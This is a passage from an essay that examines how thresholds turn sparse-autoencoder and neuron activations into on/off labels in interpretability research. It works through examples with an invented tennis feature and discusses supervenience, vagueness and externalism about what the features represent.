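Here I_i measures how much worse the reconstruction would be without the feature when its score is at the threshold. λ is a fixed penalty for each active feature, however strong its activation, and p_i(θ_i) is the density of scores at the threshold. The slope estimate uses only inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around θ_i.

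If some scores do fall there, the slope is zero only when the average I_i equals λ. The threshold settles where a barely active feature improves the reconstruction by just enough to offset its penalty. Its position therefore depends on the training data and on λ, which the researchers choose. The formula does not require the threshold to fall in a gap between tennis texts and other texts.

Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input, have no fixed threshold. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes the Top-K rule as a threshold that moves from input to input:

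$$a_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{if } z_i(x) \ge \tau_k(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where τ_k(x) is the k-th largest score on input x. A feature can then turn off although its own score stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three features and k = 2, in which a single number x describes the input and the scores are

$$z_1 = 1, \qquad z_2 = x + 2, \qquad z_3 = 2 - x$$

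At x = 0 the three features score 1, 2 and 2, so the first is off. At x = 2 they score 1, 4 and 0, and at x = −2 they score 1, 0 and 4, so the first is on in both cases. Its score is always 1, but it is off whenever x is between −1 and 1, because the other two features score higher.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an autoencoder that, during training, keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n inputs instead of the k largest for each input. A difficult text can therefore have more active features than an easy one, but whether a feature is on for one text depends on which other texts are in the batch. To avoid this dependence after training, the method switches to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest positive activation in each batch, averaged over batches.

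### Quantile thresholds and Network Dissection

A quantile threshold keeps a fixed share of a unit's activations, and an influential example comes from image recognition. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to know which units in image networks respond to which visual concepts. A unit of this kind looks at every part of an image in turn and so produces a map of activations. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them pixel by pixel, and ran it through each network. They then chose a threshold T_k for each unit k such that

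$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

where the probability is over all locations in all the images. This keeps the top 0.5% of the unit's activations, whether they are strong or weak. A unit whose activations reach 100 and one whose activations never exceed 0.1 are on equally often, and even a unit in an untrained network has a top 0.5%.

The next step turns a whole unit into a yes or a no. Bau and colleagues enlarged each activation map to the size of its image and marked the pixels that reached the threshold. They compared this area, M_k(x), with the area L_c(x) that the labels assign to a concept c. Their score, intersection over union, divides the area the two share by the area they cover together, with both totalled over the images:

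$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

*Network Dissection* called a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This is a low bar, since two areas of the same size score 0.04 when the overlap covers less than 8% of each. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that the best examples in *Network Dissection* reach only about 0.3.

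For very common concepts, though, the two thresholds together can make it impossible for any unit to count as a detector. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label. Suppose one colour covers 20% of the pixels and a unit is on only inside that colour. The unit is on for about 0.5% of the pixels, so its score is about 0.5/20, or 0.025, which is too low for it to count as a detector of that colour.

Bau and colleagues reply that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks, which were their main interest, more than it supports the claim that a particular unit detects lamps. They also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. Among the units that people found interpretable in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted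 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people.

In another experiment they replaced the 256 units of that layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures preserve all the information in the layer, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The number of detectors therefore depends on which units are chosen, not only on the information in the layer.

Researchers still use the 0.04 cut-off. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies it to 512 directions learned from the image network ResNet18 and counts 407 of them as interpretable.

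### Ten activations under four rules

The rules can be compared on an invented tennis feature and ten short texts. The zero rule counts the feature as on when its activation is above 0, and the fixed rule when it is above 2. The quantile rule uses the top 20% here, which is two texts, because 0.5% of ten texts is less than one. The Top-K rule counts the feature as on when it scores above the k-th highest of the other features on the same text, and the table gives that k-th score.

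| Text | Activation | Zero | Fixed | Quantile | Score to beat | Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djokovic saved two match points | 9.1 | on | on | on | 4.0 | on |
| a backhand down the line | 6.4 | on | on | on | 7.0 | off |
| the queue for Wimbledon tickets | 5.2 | on | on | off | 3.1 | on |
| her second serve hit the net | 3.0 | on | on | off | 3.5 | off |
| a new badminton racket | 2.4 | on | on | off | 1.9 | on |
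| the umpire stopped the cricket | 1.8 | on | off | off | 2.2 | off |
| the court adjourned at noon | 0.7 | on | off | off | 0.5 | on |
| the ball began at midnight | 0.3 | on | off | off | 0.9 | off |
| add the stock and simmer | 0 | off | off | off | 0.4 | off |
| the deadline for tax returns | 0 | off | off | off | 0.6 | off |

The tennis feature is on for eight texts under the zero rule, five under the fixed rule, two under the quantile rule and four under the Top-K rule. The zero, fixed and quantile rules apply different cut-offs to the same activation, so if the feature is on for a text under the quantile rule, it is also on under the other two. No single cut-off on the feature's own activation could produce the Top-K column, because Top-K turns the feature on for the adjourned court, at 0.7, and off for the backhand, at 6.4. The feature is off for the backhand because enough other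 features have higher activations on that text.

The quantile rule depends on the other texts in a different way. If we add ten more recipes with an activation of 0, the top 20% grows from two texts to four, and the feature turns on for the Wimbledon queue and the second serve, even though their activations have not changed. Adding recipes does not change the existing entries in the fixed column.

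### Choosing examples to explain a feature

Researchers explain a feature from a selection of examples. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated this task by having GPT-4 write explanations of neurons in an older model, GPT-2, and then score them by how well it could predict a neuron's activations from the explanation alone. Here too, the threshold applies to whole units. Of the 307,200 neurons, OpenAI singled out just over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the explanation covers most of the neuron's behaviour on the texts that activate it most.

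Taking the n most activating texts is a quantile rule with a very high cut-off. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared it with alternatives in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded SAE activations on 10 million tokens and showed a language model 40 32-token examples for each feature. Explanations based only on the top examples were concise and specific but often failed to fit the weaker activations. Drawing examples equally from each tenth of the activation range made some explanations too broad to be useful. In the tennis example, the top two texts suggest "tennis", whereas all eight texts with a positive activation might suggest "sports, courts and balls".

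There is also a threshold within each example, because the explaining model needs to know which words matter. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) highlights tokens whose activation exceeds a set share of the feature's maximum, 60% for one method of explanation and 30% for another:

$$a_i(x) > 0.6 \max_{x'} a_i(x') \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_i(x) > 0.3 \max_{x'} a_i(x')$$

If 9.1 is the tennis feature's maximum, these thresholds are about 5.5 and 2.7. The higher threshold keeps the first two texts, and the lower one keeps the first four. Because both thresholds depend on the maximum, a single extreme activation in the reference data can change the threshold for every other text.

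Paulo and colleagues test an explanation of a feature by checking whether a language model can use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. They defend this yes-or-no test by pointing out that SAE features are zero on nearly every text. A predictor that outputs the feature's average non-zero activation when it expects the feature to be active, and zero otherwise, could therefore capture most of the variation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use a higher threshold. They call a feature monosemantic if the inputs on which its activation is at least some number ε share a meaning, so the definition excludes weaker activations.

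### Matching a feature to a concept

Researchers sometimes start with a concept, such as tennis, and look for the feature that matches it best. The usual score, F1, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the texts with the feature on that are about the concept, and recall is the share of the texts about the concept for which the feature is on:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

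The first four texts in the table are about tennis and the other six are not, so the four rules give the same feature different scores.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4/8 | 4/4 | 0.67 |
| Fixed | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |
| Quantile | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| Top-K | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.50 |

The zero rule and the quantile rule both score 0.67. The zero rule includes four texts that have nothing to do with tennis, while the quantile rule misses half of the tennis texts.

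Some researchers fix the threshold in advance. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, count a feature as on when its activation exceeds 10⁻⁶, which is practically the zero rule. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead choose the threshold that makes F1 as high as possible. For a concept c they search over all the features j and all thresholds τ:

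$$\max_{j,\,\tau} \; F_1\big(\text{concept } c \text{ applies to } x,\;\; a_j(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

For the tennis feature, any threshold above 2.4 and up to 3.0 gives a perfect score of 1. But a threshold chosen to fit ten texts may fit other texts less well, so Peng and colleagues choose j and τ on one set of texts and report the score on another.

F1 and intersection over union (IoU) can be calculated from each other, since F1 = 2 IoU/(1 + IoU). The IoU cut-off of 0.04 in *Network Dissection* corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08, far below every score in the table. Neither measure depends on how strong an activation is once it has crossed the threshold. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision and recall scores have the same limitation, and propose a measure that uses predicted activation values but takes more compute.

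### Features as sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues identify what a feature has learned with its activation region, the set of inputs that turn it on, because a direction alone does not determine which inputs belong to a feature. Two features with the same direction but different constants b_i turn on for different inputs. Researchers also interpret features by looking at examples, so they already work with sets in practice. Zhang and colleagues treat a human concept as a set too, so "this feature represents tennis" means that the two sets match.

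They distinguish three degrees to which a feature can match a concept. A feature detects a concept if it is on for practically every instance of the concept, even if it is also on for other things. It separates the concept if, in the available data, it is on for instances of the concept and nothing else. It approximates the concept if this match also holds, within some margin of error, at points in activation space where there are no data. The tennis feature detects tennis under the zero rule but does not separate it from badminton.

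The shape of a feature's region limits which concepts the feature can separate. A ReLU feature's region has a flat boundary, and JumpReLU moves that boundary but keeps it flat. A single feature of either kind can therefore separate a concept only if some flat boundary has all the instances on one side and everything else on the other. In a two-dimensional scatter of points, this works for a cluster at the edge but not for one surrounded by others. Several flat boundaries together can enclose a surrounded cluster. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a cluster, the best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.405, and requiring seven features to be on together raised it to 0.887.

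A Top-K region can have a more complicated shape because competing features add boundaries. In the example with three scores, the first feature's region consists of everything below −1 and everything above 1. Hindupur and colleagues describe the regions of a Top-K autoencoder without constant terms as collections of pyramids that start at the origin and extend forever. Doubling h doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged, so only the direction of h matters. Such an autoencoder suits concepts that differ in direction, while ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate.

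A single Top-K feature can therefore represent what would take several ReLU features. Zhang and colleagues looked at 15 concepts: ten kinds of image and the five possible star ratings of reviews. For 12 of them, the best match from either kind of autoencoder was a single Top-K feature.

These regions resemble macro regions, except that they can overlap. A text about the French Open, for example, can turn on both a tennis feature and a France feature. Macro regions cannot overlap, so the closer counterpart of a macro state is the complete list of features that are on, which Zhang and colleagues call an activation pattern. With m features, there are up to 2^m patterns.

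Hindupur and colleagues prove that the regions of these patterns partition the activation space. Each point has exactly one pattern, so the patterns meet both conditions that Ehmann identifies for macro regions. A feature's region is the union of the regions of all patterns in which it is on, just as "warmer than 300 K" is the union of many macro regions.

An autoencoder also keeps more information than a list of macro states. In the helium example, all the gases in one macro region had the same Boltzmannian temperature, but within one activation pattern the activations and the reconstruction still vary with h. This variation is lost only when a researcher replaces the activations with "on" and "off".

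### Which thresholds does the computation use?

We can test whether a threshold is part of the autoencoder's computation by moving it and checking whether the reconstruction changes. Suppose the fixed threshold of 2 in the tennis example is a JumpReLU threshold. If we raise it to 2.5, the badminton text's activation drops from 2.4 to 0, and the reconstruction loses 2.4 times the tennis direction. The constants b_i of a ReLU autoencoder and the number k of a Top-K autoencoder also pass this test.

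A researcher who changes the quantile rule to keep the top 10% of activations instead of the top 20% gets a different list of texts but the same reconstruction. Researchers also apply the 0.04 cut-off, the rules for choosing examples and the threshold τ in an F1 search only after the activations have their final values.

The same fixed threshold can be an analyst's rule for labelling texts or part of the autoencoder itself, depending on how researchers use it. Gao and colleagues made it part of the autoencoder by taking autoencoders trained with Top-K and replacing Top-K with a fixed threshold. The reconstructions were as good as with Top-K as long as no more features were active on average than during training, and worse when more were active.

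The original network uses none of these thresholds. Any cut-offs of its own, such as the ReLU in each neuron, apply to neurons and not to SAE features. Training an autoencoder on the network's activations doesn't change its output unless researchers then replace those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their largest autoencoder, the modified GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The autoencoder's thresholds did affect the output in that experiment, but the output came from an altered model.

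## Do thresholded labels supervene on the weights?

Take one feature of a network and keep the dictionary and the threshold t as they are. The label is then a number that depends on the input x and the weights w:

$$L(x; w) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(x; w) > t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For any weights and any input, the network's arithmetic yields exactly one activation, and comparing it with t yields exactly one label. Two networks with the same design and the same weights therefore cannot have different labels on the same input. So for a given input, the label supervenes on the weights. The design has to be the same because the same weights would give a different calculation if the layers were arranged differently or another function replaced ReLU.

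The sharpness of the threshold makes no difference to supervenience, just as it made none in the case of the pass mark. If t is 2 and a slight change to one weight raises the activation from 1.99 to 2.01, the label changes, but the weights have changed too.

Some supervenience relations are stronger than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of metals, whose electrical and thermal conductivity vary together according to the Wiedemann–Franz law. Each supervenes on the other, but perhaps only in worlds where that law holds. The label supervenes on the weights as a matter of arithmetic, so the relation would hold under any laws of nature.

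"Keeping the dictionary" means applying the same e_i and b_i to the activations of both networks. In practice, a researcher who retrains a network may also retrain the autoencoder. The weights then affect the label through both the activations and the dictionary learned from them, and the label also depends on the data and random initialization used to train the autoencoder.

None of this conflicts with Ehmann, who accepts that the micro state of a gas fixes its Boltzmannian temperature.

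### From the label back to the activation

With a threshold of t = 2, activations of 2.1 and 9 both give the label 1. Different activations can share a label, so the activation does not supervene on the label. The weights do not supervene on it either, because many different sets of weights give the label 1 on the same input.

This parallels Ehmann's result, with the activation in place of thermodynamic temperature and the label in place of Boltzmannian temperature. As with the gas, this happens because the coarser value stays constant over a range, not because it jumps. JumpReLU also jumps at its threshold, but it gives different outputs for 2.1 and 9.

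The failure matters less here than in physics, because interpretability researchers compute the activation first and get the label from it, rather than trying to derive activations from labels. The failure becomes a problem only if someone discards the activations and offers the labels as a complete description of the features.

### Thresholds set from data

Now suppose that a researcher sets the threshold so that 20% of the activations on a collection of reference texts, R, exceed it. This threshold depends on both the texts and the weights, so we can write it as q_R(w). The label becomes

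$$L(x; w, R) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(x; w) > q_R(w)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on some text. The feature is on if the reference data give a threshold of 2, but off if different reference data give a threshold of 4. The weights, the text and the dictionary are the same in both cases, so this label does not supervene on them.

Supervenience fails for the quantile label because the proposed base leaves out the reference data. The sharp boundary is not the cause, since a graded label can have the same problem. If the researcher divides the activation by the threshold instead of comparing the two, the score is 3/2 = 1.5 with the first data and 3/4 = 0.75 with the second. This score varies smoothly with the activation but still depends on R, whereas a fixed threshold of 2 gives a sharp label that does not depend on R.

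Even if R is the network's own training data, the weights do not determine the quantiles, because two training sets can lead to the same weights and different quantiles. For example, suppose we fit a straight line to three points that lie exactly on it, then add a hundred more points near one end of the same line. The fitted slope and intercept stay the same, but the heights of the points have a different distribution, so their top 20% starts at a different value.

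The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* calls the converse of supervenience determination, which suggests a simple test of a proposed base: hold it fixed and see whether the label can still vary. For the labels that interpretability researchers use, a base that passes the test is

$$L = F(w, x, D, r, R)$$

where D is the dictionary, r is the rule for setting the threshold and R is whatever data the rule uses. Under a Top-K rule, D has to include every feature, because the features compete. Under the BatchTopK rule used in training, R includes the other texts in the batch.

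Enlarging the base is informative if we ask which additions the label needs and whether they are facts about the network. Supervenience on some larger base is not informative by itself, because anything supervenes on a large enough base. Tomorrow's weather, for example, supervenes on a network's weights together with tomorrow's weather. A quantile label resembles the price of the copied El Greco, which depends on the painting's history and the art market as well as on the canvas.

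The dictionary also depends partly on researchers' choices. Drawing on how biologists and neuroscientists study mechanisms, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the assumption that a network has one true decomposition and argues that the best level of description depends largely on what researchers want to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that choosing a method commits a researcher to theoretical assumptions. A researcher who trains an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear, and one who chooses Top-K or JumpReLU also assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important.

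If the supervenience base includes the dictionary, it need not also include the data used to train the dictionary. Similarly, we need the pass mark to work out who passed an exam, but not a record of how the examiners chose it.

### Networks that compute the same function

Even a fixed threshold can give different labels to two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives the input 1, with an incoming weight of 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. Its activation is 1.5 and the output is 3. Doubling the incoming weight to 3 and halving the outgoing weight to 1 raises the activation to 3 but leaves the output unchanged. With a threshold of t = 2, the neuron counts as off in the first network and on in the second.

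The two networks agree on every other input as well, since both output 3x when x is positive and 0 when it is not. This works because ReLU has the property that ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for a neuron with incoming weights u, constant b and outgoing weights v:

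$$(u,\; b,\; v) \;\to\; (cu,\; cb,\; v/c), \qquad c > 0$$

The neuron's activation becomes c times as large, and its effect on the next layer stays the same. If the activation is above zero, we can therefore choose c to put it on either side of any positive threshold. Functions without this property, such as GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, do not allow this exact change.

The example shows that labels do not supervene on the function a network computes, meaning its outputs for all possible inputs. It is consistent with labels supervening on weights, because the two networks have different weights. The outputs also do not supervene on the label. If we raise the second network's outgoing weight from 1 to 5, the neuron is still on, but the output rises from 3 to 15.

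Rescaling can also affect an SAE that takes the activations of individual neurons as input, because doubling one activation moves the point h and changes the scores of the features that depend on that neuron. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by training their SAEs on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. If a neuron's outgoing weights shrink to compensate for its larger activation, the layer adds the same amount as before.

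We could also rescale an SAE's features, by doubling e_i and b_i and halving d_i. Setting the length of every d_i to one rules this out, so a fixed threshold is less arbitrary for SAE features than for neurons.

Rescaling is only one of several ways to change the weights without changing the function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes others:

- Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the same. The label "neuron 7 is on" may then become "neuron 8 is on".
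- Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also preserves the function, but two neurons are now on where one was before.
- A "nuisance neuron" has arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. It can be on for every text about tennis without affecting the output at all.

The nuisance neuron shows why Barez and colleagues require a feature to have a causal bearing on its concept. Without that condition, anyone could give a network a tennis feature by adding a neuron that the rest of the network ignores.

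### Can a threshold avoid both problems?

Rescaling a neuron's activations does not change a label set by a quantile threshold. If every activation doubles, so does the value above which the top 20% lie. In the example, if the reference data put the threshold at 1.2 in the first network, it is 2.4 in the second, and the neuron is on in both, with activations of 1.5 and 3. But the label then depends on the reference data. A fixed threshold avoids that dependence but makes the label depend on the scale of the neuron's activations, which the neuron's function does not determine.

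A threshold of zero avoids both problems, because multiplying a number by a positive c never changes whether it is above zero. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore compares networks by the regions of input space where their neurons are active, so that arbitrary differences in scale don't affect the result. But a zero threshold counts even the faintest activation as on.

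Another option is to apply the threshold to the neuron's contribution, its activation times its outgoing weight. This is 3 in both networks (1.5 × 2 in the first and 3 × 1 in the second). *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses a similar quantity to decide which neurons to remove from a network: the variance of each neuron's activation times the squared length of its outgoing weight vector. It proves that rescaling neurons doesn't change this product but can put a ranking by variance alone in any order.

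In a deeper network, though, the neurons in the next layer can also be rescaled. If we triple the incoming weights of a neuron that receives the contribution of 3, the contribution becomes 9, and smaller outgoing weights from that neuron can cancel the change. A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring the effect on the network's output, for instance by setting the original neuron to zero and recording how much the output changes. In the example, the output falls from 3 to 0 in both networks. Setting the neuron to zero requires no reference data, but replacing its activation with its average would. Measuring the effect on the output also changes the question from how strongly the neuron responds to how much it affects the output.

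Scale is not always irrelevant, however. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling changes how quickly a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other. Suppose we train both networks to raise their output on the input 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, which for the incoming weight equals the outgoing weight and vice versa. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives

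$$(1.5 + 0.2)(2 + 0.15) \approx 3.66, \qquad (3 + 0.1)(1 + 0.3) = 4.03$$

So two networks that were equivalent before the step differ after it. The difference in labels is an artefact if we want to describe what the network does now, but the difference in scale behind it can affect how the network would learn. Some training methods avoid this effect by treating rescaled networks alike.

### Different weights with the same label

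A property is multiply realisable when different underlying states can produce it. Labels are multiply realisable, since one set of weights may give an activation of 2.1 and another an activation of 9, and both count as on. Supervenience allows this because it can be many-to-one.

Many different weights can give a network the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer of 64, for example, gives about 10⁸⁹ equivalent arrangements. In a trained ReLU network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, *Flat oceans* (2026) found 3,221 independent directions in which a tiny change to the weights had no first-order effect on the outputs for 10,000 images. Rescaling accounted for only 192 of these, and most of the rest belonged to another family of changes, which the paper constructs layer by layer. Under such changes, most of the neurons' activations on a given image can stay on the same side of a threshold,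 so many different weights can share both their outputs and their labels.

Ehmann stresses that the failure he describes is not multiple realisability, because in his case the many values belong to the theory that needs explaining. In a network, many different weights can give the same label, which is multiple realisation and is harmless. Many different activations can also share a label, and this becomes a failure of supervenience when someone tries to recover the activation from the label.

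*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sorts theories of consciousness using a hierarchy of five levels, with behaviour as the coarsest. In its strict version, the organisation at a finer level guarantees the organisation at a coarser one. A thresholded label does not fit between the weights and the behaviour in such a hierarchy. Although the weights fix the label, the label does not fix the output, as changing the outgoing weight from 1 to 5 showed.

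### If "on" has no exact threshold

Researchers may call a feature "on" without an exact threshold in mind. Suppose they would accept any threshold from 1.8 to 2.5. For each threshold in that range, the label is a function of the weights and the input, so it supervenes on them.

One account of vagueness, supervaluationism, builds on this idea. On this account, a statement is indeterminate if it is true on some acceptable ways of making its vague terms precise and false on others. Heagren gives the example of a claim that something with vague borders is exactly 12 miles wide. Similarly, a feature is definitely on at an activation of 9 and definitely off at 1, but at 2.1 it is indeterminate whether the feature is on. As long as the range of acceptable thresholds stays the same, these three verdicts also supervene on the weights and the input, so two identical networks given the same input cannot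 differ in whether a feature is a borderline case.

Epistemicism, the rival account, holds that "on" has an exact threshold but that nobody can know where it is. On this view, the label supervenes on the weights for the same reason as it does with a threshold of 2, although we cannot always know whether it applies.

The ends of the range are also vague. It would be odd to insist that 1.8 is acceptable and 1.799 is not. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and Chen (2020) argues in *Nomic Vagueness* that any division into "yes", "no" and "borderline" is too exact to capture it. Higher-order vagueness is also compatible with supervenience. If two networks have the same activation on an input, and people use "on" in the same way for both, neither can be a clearer case of "on" than the other.

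Whether a feature is on depends partly on how people use the word "on". If one research group accepts thresholds from 1.8 to 2.5 and another accepts thresholds from 3 to 4, an activation of 2.7 is definitely on for the first group and definitely off for the second. The supervenience base therefore has to include the standard of the group that applies the word.

### Does a threshold leave a trace in the network?

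Chen mainly discusses the Past Hypothesis, the proposal that the universe began in a macro state of very low entropy. Many physicists and philosophers use it to explain why time seems to have a direction. Chen argues that the Past Hypothesis may be a fundamental law but that macro states are vague. For example, a gas of 100 billion molecules can be in equilibrium with exactly half of them on each side of its box. It is still in equilibrium with one more on the left, but there is no exact number at which equilibrium ends.

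We could make the law exact by choosing a precise region of phase space for the initial macro state. But if the boundary of that region were slightly different, nearly every history that the law allowed would still be allowed. So in a typical world, nothing about the matter reflects exactly where the boundary lies. In Chen's terms, the exact boundary is not "traceable". Chen contrasts it with the gravitational constant, which is traceable because if it were 6.68 instead of 6.6743 (in the usual units), a typical history that obeys the actual law of gravity would become impossible.

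Chen distinguishes traceability from David Lewis's thesis that the laws supervene on the particular facts of the world, and argues that neither implies the other. The distinction is also useful for networks, because a label can supervene on the weights, the input and the threshold t even if t leaves no trace in the network.

A threshold that researchers apply only to finished activations leaves no trace, because moving it changes only the labels. Even Chen's boundary leaves more of a trace, since moving it would make a few histories near it possible or impossible.

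The activations can still give a reason to prefer some thresholds. If a feature's activation were always either below 1 or above 4, all thresholds between 1 and 4 would give the same labels, and choosing one of them would be sensible. But nothing in the network would favour 2 over 3. Chen similarly says of the Past Hypothesis that evidence might narrow down the candidate boundaries without ever singling one out.

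He also proposes a quantum theory that would make the boundary traceable. In it, the initial macro state directly determines the fundamental quantum state of the universe, so the exact boundary affects what happens. Similarly, a threshold is traceable in a network when it enters the computation. The zero in a neuron's ReLU is traceable because the network's outputs would change if the cut-off were 0.5. A JumpReLU threshold is traceable in the autoencoder but not in the original model.

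The comparison is limited because Chen objects to untraceable boundaries in fundamental laws, and researchers do not usually present a threshold as a law. An untraceable threshold is acceptable as a tool for sorting texts, but researchers would be wrong to conclude from it that the network itself switches a feature on at 2.

### What the words attached to a feature mean

A feature's explanation depends on more facts outside the weights than its label does. Suppose a researcher explains a feature as "water". The weights, dictionary and threshold fix which texts turn the feature on, but they may not fix whether it represents water.

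In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is a different substance, XYZ. When its inhabitants say "water", they refer to XYZ, and when we say it, we refer to water, even though the difference is not in anyone's head. Externalism is the view that what our words and thoughts are about depends partly on our surroundings. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if externalism is true of people, it is probably true of AI systems too.

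Suppose engineers on both planets train networks on texts that match letter for letter and end up with the same weights. The networks then have the same activations and labels on every input. If externalism is true, one may have a feature for water and the other a feature for XYZ, so what the feature represents does not supervene on the weights, the input, the dictionary and the threshold. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) likewise warn against looking only at a system's computation to find out what it represents, although they allow that internal states help determine what it represents.

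The labels may also depend on history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses theories on which a state represents something because of its evolutionary past or its record of successful use. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained language model, the copy would give the same outputs, but on such a theory its features would not represent anything at first. The paper presents such cases as a challenge to theories that rely on evolutionary history alone, and notes that a system could acquire content later by learning from its successes and failures.

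The same paper raises Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, which applies to the tennis feature. If the feature is on for a text about badminton, it might be a tennis feature that is on by mistake or a racket-sports feature that is correctly on. The same texts turn it on under both readings, so a list of its labels cannot determine which reading is correct.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The first condition again depends on the reference data. In a collection of texts where tennis is the only ball game, a feature that responds to all ball games identifies the tennis texts perfectly. On the sports pages of a newspaper, the feature also responds to other ball games, so it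 carries less information about tennis even though the weights are the same.

The choice of explanation also depends on the writer's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues argue that a feature is polysemantic only relative to human concepts, since the set of inputs that activate it always forms a concept of its own. A feature that responds to tennis and badminton seems to have two meanings only to someone who has no word for racket sports.

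Chalmers partly avoids the dependence on surroundings by distinguishing "wide" content, which depends on the environment, from "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal states. Instead of "water", a researcher could describe the feature as standing for "the clear liquid around here", which fits the networks on both planets. Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes of interpretability, and that seems right for a researcher who wants to predict which texts will turn a feature on. The narrow content could then supervene on the network even though the wide content does not. This problem does not depend on thresholds, because it would be the same if researchers attached their explanations to graded activations.

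### What supervenes on what

In the table, "network" means a network's weights together with its design.

| Does this supervene ... | ... on this? | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label with a fixed threshold | Network, input, dictionary and threshold | Yes | Each activation has exactly one label |
| Activation | Label | No | With t = 2, activations of 2.1 and 9 are both on |
| Label with a quantile threshold | Network, input and dictionary | No | An activation of 3 is on if the data set t at 2 and off if they set it at 4 |
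| Label with a quantile threshold | Network, input, dictionary, quantile and reference data | Yes | These fix both the activation and the threshold |
| A neuron's label with a fixed threshold above zero | The function the network computes, the input and the threshold | No | Rescaling moves the activation from 1.5 to 3 and leaves the output at 3 |
| Number of neurons that are on | The function the network computes and the input | No | Duplicating a neuron leaves the function the same |
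| "Definitely on", "definitely off" or borderline | Network, input, dictionary and the standard for using "on" | Yes | The same activation has the same status under the same standard |
| What a feature represents | Network, input, dictionary and threshold | No, if externalism is true | Identical networks could represent water on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth |

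## What does a yes-or-no label leave out?

Activations of 2.1 and 9 could safely share a label if both stood for the same thing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that a researcher who shows that a feature activates exactly when some concept is present must also explain why it activates as strongly as it does, or claim that the strength has no significance. Several studies bear on that claim. The earlier ones examine neurons, and the later ones mostly examine SAE features.

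### Different concepts at different strengths

*Network Dissection* described each unit by its top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also examined the lower activations. They sorted the non-zero activations of each neuron in the last layer of ResNet18 into five groups by size, then searched for the combination of three concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "and not", that best matched each group. Neuron 455 responded to streets in every group, but in more specific settings as the activation rose. Neuron 368 responded to windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third, so knowing only that it is on is not enough to determine which of these is in the picture.

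The weakest activations often had no specific meaning. In 93% of the 128 neurons sampled, the lowest group of activations matched only something like "black or blue or grey". Untrained networks gave the same kind of result, so a threshold a little above zero would remove these activations with little loss. DenseNet161 has both negative and positive activations in the layer studied, and its unspecific activations were mostly in the middle group, near zero. Most of its neurons had specific concepts at both ends of the range, so no single threshold can separate both ends from the middle.

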